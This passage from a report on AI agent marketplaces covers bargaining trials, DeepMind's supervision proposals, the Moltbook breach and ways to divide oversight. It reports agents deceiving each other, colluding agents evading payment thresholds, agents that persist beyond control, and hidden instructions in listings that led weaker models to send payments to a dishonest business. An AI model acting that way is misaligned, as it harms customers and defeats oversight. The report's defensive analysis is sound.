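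The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran with simple agent software, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully. The simulated agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, whereas a customer's real agent could remember which restaurants had been slow but good.

### Project Deal: a weaker agent got worse prices

An agent can also find the right item and pay too much for it. Anthropic measured this in Project Deal, the trial in which agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents, which all used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

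Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and items but no actual exchange of goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35.

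The price estimates may be too high, because Opus agents may have picked better opportunities as well as bargained better. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave their deals an average of 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, chance could easily produce that split, so the survey doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference. But the participants saw all four results side by side, while an ordinary customer would see only one.

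### What a marketplace owner could correct

The first offer's advantage is probably the easiest problem to fix. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then deliver them together. The customer's agent could also wait for several replies before choosing, which requires no central body.

Poor search is harder to fix without a central arbiter. The agents did best when someone gave them three well-chosen businesses, and whoever makes that list needs to know what every business offers. The owner of a good search service can therefore help customers, but can also favour the businesses that pay it. This favouritism would be easier to detect if agents could use several competing services.

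An owner could also check what businesses claim about themselves. Some of the restaurants in the Microsoft market advertised fake awards or hid instructions to agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Removing that text before agents read it would protect customers whose agents run on weaker models.

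An arbiter that only settles disputes would not help with unequal bargaining skill. In the ruby sale, both agents accepted the price and neither broke a promise, so there was nothing to decide. An owner that sees every sale could publish past prices for similar goods, or tell customers when their model tends to get worse deals. But the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, and an owner on commission may not want to help buyers get lower prices because it earns more from higher ones. Auction houses have the same reason to tolerate inflated bids.

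Neither experiment shows how agents would manage without a central owner, because both markets had an honest one that charged nothing. Microsoft's software carried every message and payment. Anthropic ran its market on its office messaging system and settled each person's balance with a gift card. Anthropic's traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice. They handed over their goods in person, so anyone who cheated would have had to face the buyer at work.

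## Supervised agent markets: the arguments from safety and concentrated power

The owner of a marketplace sees every trade. That helps the owner charge high fees, but it can also help the owner detect a fraud that looks to each victim like one bad deal. Some researchers want supervisors to see whole economies of AI agents in the same way, and to have the power to step in when agents collude or set off a crash. Supervisors could also use that power to shut people out of those economies.

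### Google DeepMind's two proposals

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., Google DeepMind, September 2025) classifies agent markets by how they begin and how closely they connect to the human economy. An emergent market forms as people start using agents, while an intentional one has a designer. Money and crises can pass in and out of a permeable market but not an impermeable one.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
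|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents trade in ordinary markets | Agents deal mostly with each other because dealing with people is awkward |
| Intentional | A supervised market with controlled links to the outside | A sealed market for experiments |

They expect that, unless somebody acts, the market will be emergent, meaning nobody designed it, and permeable, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. A completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents couldn't buy anything for people. One compromise is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. But no single exchange can enforce that supervision, because traders can go to a laxer one. Enforcing it would require an agreement among the exchanges or an authority over all of them.

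Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give a further reason for supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that use each other's skills. To write a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends. Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, so they might not notice when a network became dangerous. The paper proposes four layers of protection:

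1. Market rules give every agent a verified owner, require deposits for risky work, and slow or stop trade in an emergency.
2. Entry standards require each agent to resist manipulation and have a reliable off switch.
3. Monitors look for collusion, concentrations of power and sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do.
4. Laws and regulators settle who is liable, set insurance requirements and limit how much power one owner can gather.

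The paper acknowledges that many of these measures still need to be developed. Most would help against ordinary fraud even if AGI never emerges this way.

Chan and colleagues offer a set of tools rather than a plan for a whole market. Some link actions to agents and their owners, some shape how agents deal with others, and some report or undo harm.

| Task | *Virtual Agent Economies* | *Distributional AGI Safety* | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |
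|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Owners control their agents' identities, and many issuers vouch for them | One central directory ties every agent to a legal owner | An optional link to an owner, which a trusted intermediary might hold |
| Matching | Auctions and open standards | Agents trade within registered roles | Open communication protocols |
| Holding funds | Smart contracts, perhaps with a special currency | Smart contracts hold deposits | Escrow services or smart contracts |
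| Verifying | Smart contracts | Smart contracts with AI judges from independent bodies | Certifiers and auditors |
| Judging | Software first, then human experts | AI and human overseers | Left open |
| Enforcing | Frozen accounts and cancelled credentials | Lost deposits, cancelled identities and market-wide pauses | Whoever can reverse the action, such as a bank |

Both DeepMind designs would centralize much of the judging and enforcing, and the later one would also centralize identification. Neither needs a central body to match every buyer with a seller.

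### What a supervisor can do that traders can't

Suppose the dishonest dataset seller makes 100 sales an hour for ten hours at a price of 6, and each buyer discovers the fraud after an hour. Without a supervisor, the seller collects 6,000. A supervisor that freezes any account after five complaints would stop the seller after about 105 sales, so the seller would get at most 630. But five dishonest rivals could also get an honest seller's account frozen by filing false complaints.

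*Virtual Agent Economies* divides market oversight into three tiers. In the first, software monitors every trade and flags anything suspicious. In the second, another automated system can put a temporary hold on an account while it collects evidence. In the third, human experts decide the hardest cases.

A supervisor could also slow or stop a whole market. The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* range from higher fees for the fastest agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel to online services. If a malicious message spread by hijacking agents and making them forward it, a service could close the agent channel while people kept using the ordinary website.

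Excluding a cheating agent works better if it can't return under another name. In the December design, neither an agent nor any agent it creates can trade until the directory has linked it to a verified legal owner. If an agent splits a fraud among ten sub-agents, each of which does something harmless by itself, investigators can also use these links to see that the sub-agents share an owner.

Rules that bind everyone can also protect careful agents. If a safety check adds 0.50 to the cost of each trade and competitors skip it, a careful agent has to charge more or earn less. A supervisor that requires everyone to run the check removes this disadvantage.

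*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes evening out spending power by giving every user the same allowance of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. A better agent might still bid more skilfully, and whoever issued the currency would decide who got an allowance.

Much of this has yet to be built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

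### Would a supervisor catch agents that collude?

There is some evidence that agents deceive each other for gain. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a 2025 simulation of an economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception, and the deceptive agents gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones. Ruan blames a lack of institutions to punish deception, but works for a foundation that is developing such institutions and has its own token. The figures also don't show that a supervisor would have caught the deception, which began with agents withholding information.

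Circular payments are probably the easiest form of collusion to find, because they leave a pattern in the transaction records. Researchers with no authority over anyone used public data alone to trace x402 money from 337 wallets back to their funder. They didn't need a central body to detect the pattern, but stopping such payments might require one.

Price-fixing is much harder to detect when sellers don't communicate. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. Suppose two sellers each have costs of 4 and charge 6. Strong competition would also produce equal prices, though close to 4, so a monitor can't tell collusion from competition unless it knows the sellers' costs, which dishonest sellers would overstate.

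Agents may also learn what triggers an investigation. If a supervisor investigates any agent that makes more than 1,000 payments a minute, ten colluding agents can avoid investigation by making 990 each. If they share an owner, the supervisor can add up their payments and get 9,900, but ten agents with different owners may look innocent. The paper therefore recommends secret thresholds that change over time.

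False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose 1,000 agents in a market of a million are colluding, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest agents. It would flag 950 colluders and 9,990 honest agents. Freezing every flagged agent would punish more than ten honest agents for each colluder, while reviewing them all would give human experts almost 11,000 cases.

A monitor that looks for suspicious trades would also miss failures like those in the sepsis experiment, where agents found dangers and left them for others to fix.

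### Moltbook: a social network with an open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can go wrong when one operator keeps every agent's identity and reputation records. Its agents post, comment and vote, and earn a score called karma. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

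Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who can read or change each record, but Moltbook had no such rules. Anyone with the key could:

- take over any of 1.5 million registered agents, including those with the most karma
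- read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services
- rewrite any post

Rewriting posts may do more damage on a network for agents than on one for people. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* that what a Moltbook agent writes depends largely on the text in its context at the time, including its own instructions and memory. An attacker could have reached thousands of agents by hiding commands in a popular post.

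Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook made its first repair 83 minutes later, but at 00:31 Wiz found that it could still change posts. Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Wiz doesn't mention any attacker having used the key, but it questions whether anyone can trust the posts, votes and karma from that period.

Central control hadn't kept out false identities either. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and nothing limited how many a person could register. Moltbook also couldn't tell an AI agent from a person running a script.

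Moltbook was a new site built in a hurry, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how well a card network protects its data. It was also a forum, not a market. If a similar operator had held payments in escrow and issued every seller's identity, one missing set of rules could have let an attacker collect the sellers' money.

Some of the evidence favours central control. Moltbook's team repaired the whole site in one night, which nobody can do for a smart contract whose code is permanently fixed. The team could also have monitored most of the activity by watching a small share of the accounts. In a sample of 47,379 agents, Dube and colleagues found that the most active 1% produced 76% of all posts and comments.

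Fortune (2026) reported that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders. A few days later, according to Digital Today, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions. The purchase also gave Meta control over the reputations of agents whose owners had signed up with a small start-up.

A change of control over a market-wide supervisor would matter far more. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a network of AI agents, could capture the supervisor and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. The supervisor's records would also show what every firm buys and from whom. Google, whose researchers wrote both proposals, introduced A2A and AP2 and could end up running part of such a market.

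Governments would want this power too. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making trade with unregistered agents illegal. Under such a law, a government that controlled the register could stop a newspaper's agents from paying suppliers or selling subscriptions by removing them from it. In 1297 French officials had to go to the fair of Lagny to arrest the Flemish merchants there, but the keeper of a register could exclude a whole country's agents remotely.

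### Agents that nobody can stop

Without a central body, a harmful agent may keep running. Suppose an agent commits fraud, controls 10,000 in cryptocurrency and pays 5 a day for rented computers. It can run for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, without earning anything more. Even its owner may be unable to stop it after losing the password.

A hosting company can still switch the agent off, and if its money is in USDC, the issuer, Circle, can block its address. But if an agent holds a currency with no issuer and keeps copies of itself with several hosting companies, a boycott might be the only way left to control it.

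Agents that run on their owners' own computers are especially hard to watch. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor them, and suggest collecting reports from those who deal with them. But a report is of limited use if the agent is anonymous, and attackers could flood the system with false reports.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find an agent's owner without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text called a canary where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to identify the agent's account. A dishonest owner could filter out a fixed phrase, so the paper also describes canaries that survive rewording, which an owner can remove only by making the agent worse at its task. Owners stay anonymous until something goes wrong, but investigators depend on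 the supplier's cooperation. The method would not work on an agent run privately by its owner, because no supplier would have its records.

Removing the centre does not prevent cascades either. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. As Chan and colleagues explain, the protocol that directs internet traffic let any network claim a route to another, with no way to verify the claim. Networks have been slow to adopt a safer version, partly because it brings little benefit until enough of them use it.

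### Dividing an arbiter's power

Several supervisors would be harder to capture than one. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for multiple independent bodies that can investigate a market and intervene. Suppose five bodies watch the same market. Each has a 90% chance of recognising a real crisis and a 2% chance each month of wrongly calling for a halt. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

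| Who can halt trade | Chance of halting a real crisis | Chance of a mistaken halt each month | Bodies someone must capture to halt trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single supervisor | 90% | 2% | 1 |
| Any one of five | More than 99.9% | 9.6% | 1 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% | 3 |
| All five together | 59% | Almost zero | 5 |

Requiring three of the five bodies to agree looks best, but the benefit shrinks if they all use the same monitoring software and make the same mistakes. The bodies would also have to share records to detect circular payments. If A pays B in one market, B pays C in a second and C pays A in a third, a body that watches only one market sees an ordinary payment. A shared database would reveal the circle, but it would also give attackers a single target again.

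Competition between arbiters can lower standards. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests letting licensed auditors and insurers compete to certify that agents are safe. But if sellers choose the auditors, lenient ones will attract more business. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. A 2009 study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than others. Insurers have more reason than auditors to be strict, because they pay when an agent they approved causes a loss.

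Ruan would divide power by task instead. One branch would write the rules for a job, another would do the work, and a third would check the result before it is released. In the dataset trade, whoever wrote the rule on duplicates could not also decide whether 400 duplicates broke it. Ruan's design relies on one blockchain, one token and several self-governing online organisations. If the largest token holders also controlled the organisations that make rules and settle disputes, the branches would not be separate in practice. Ruan illustrates the system with a design for cross-border payments rather than a trial.

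Public records would make abuse easier to prove. Both DeepMind proposals rely on tamper-proof logs. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry alters every later hash. But the log can't show that its entries were true when written or that the operator recorded everything.

Openness also conflicts with secret alarm thresholds. If nobody outside knows what triggers an investigation, a supervisor can target a rival's agents and claim that they exceeded a threshold. The supervisor could publish a hash of its thresholds in advance and reveal them a year later, so that auditors could check whether it had followed them.

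Traders can also protect themselves by leaving a marketplace, but only if they can take their reputation with them. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes signed credentials that agents can carry between platforms. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller had completed 1,000 sales, and the seller would store it under an identity that no marketplace controls. Another marketplace could then check the signature, though it would still have to decide whether to trust the first marketplace.

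A dishonest seller would show only its good credentials, so a new marketplace would need to ask the old ones about unpaid judgments, as traders asked the judge in the Champagne model. An old marketplace could lie to punish a seller for leaving. Marketplaces also have little reason to help sellers leave, so a law might have to make them issue credentials. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has already encouraged large platforms to work with their competitors' services. But if one register covers every market, a banned agent has no other market to take its credentials to.
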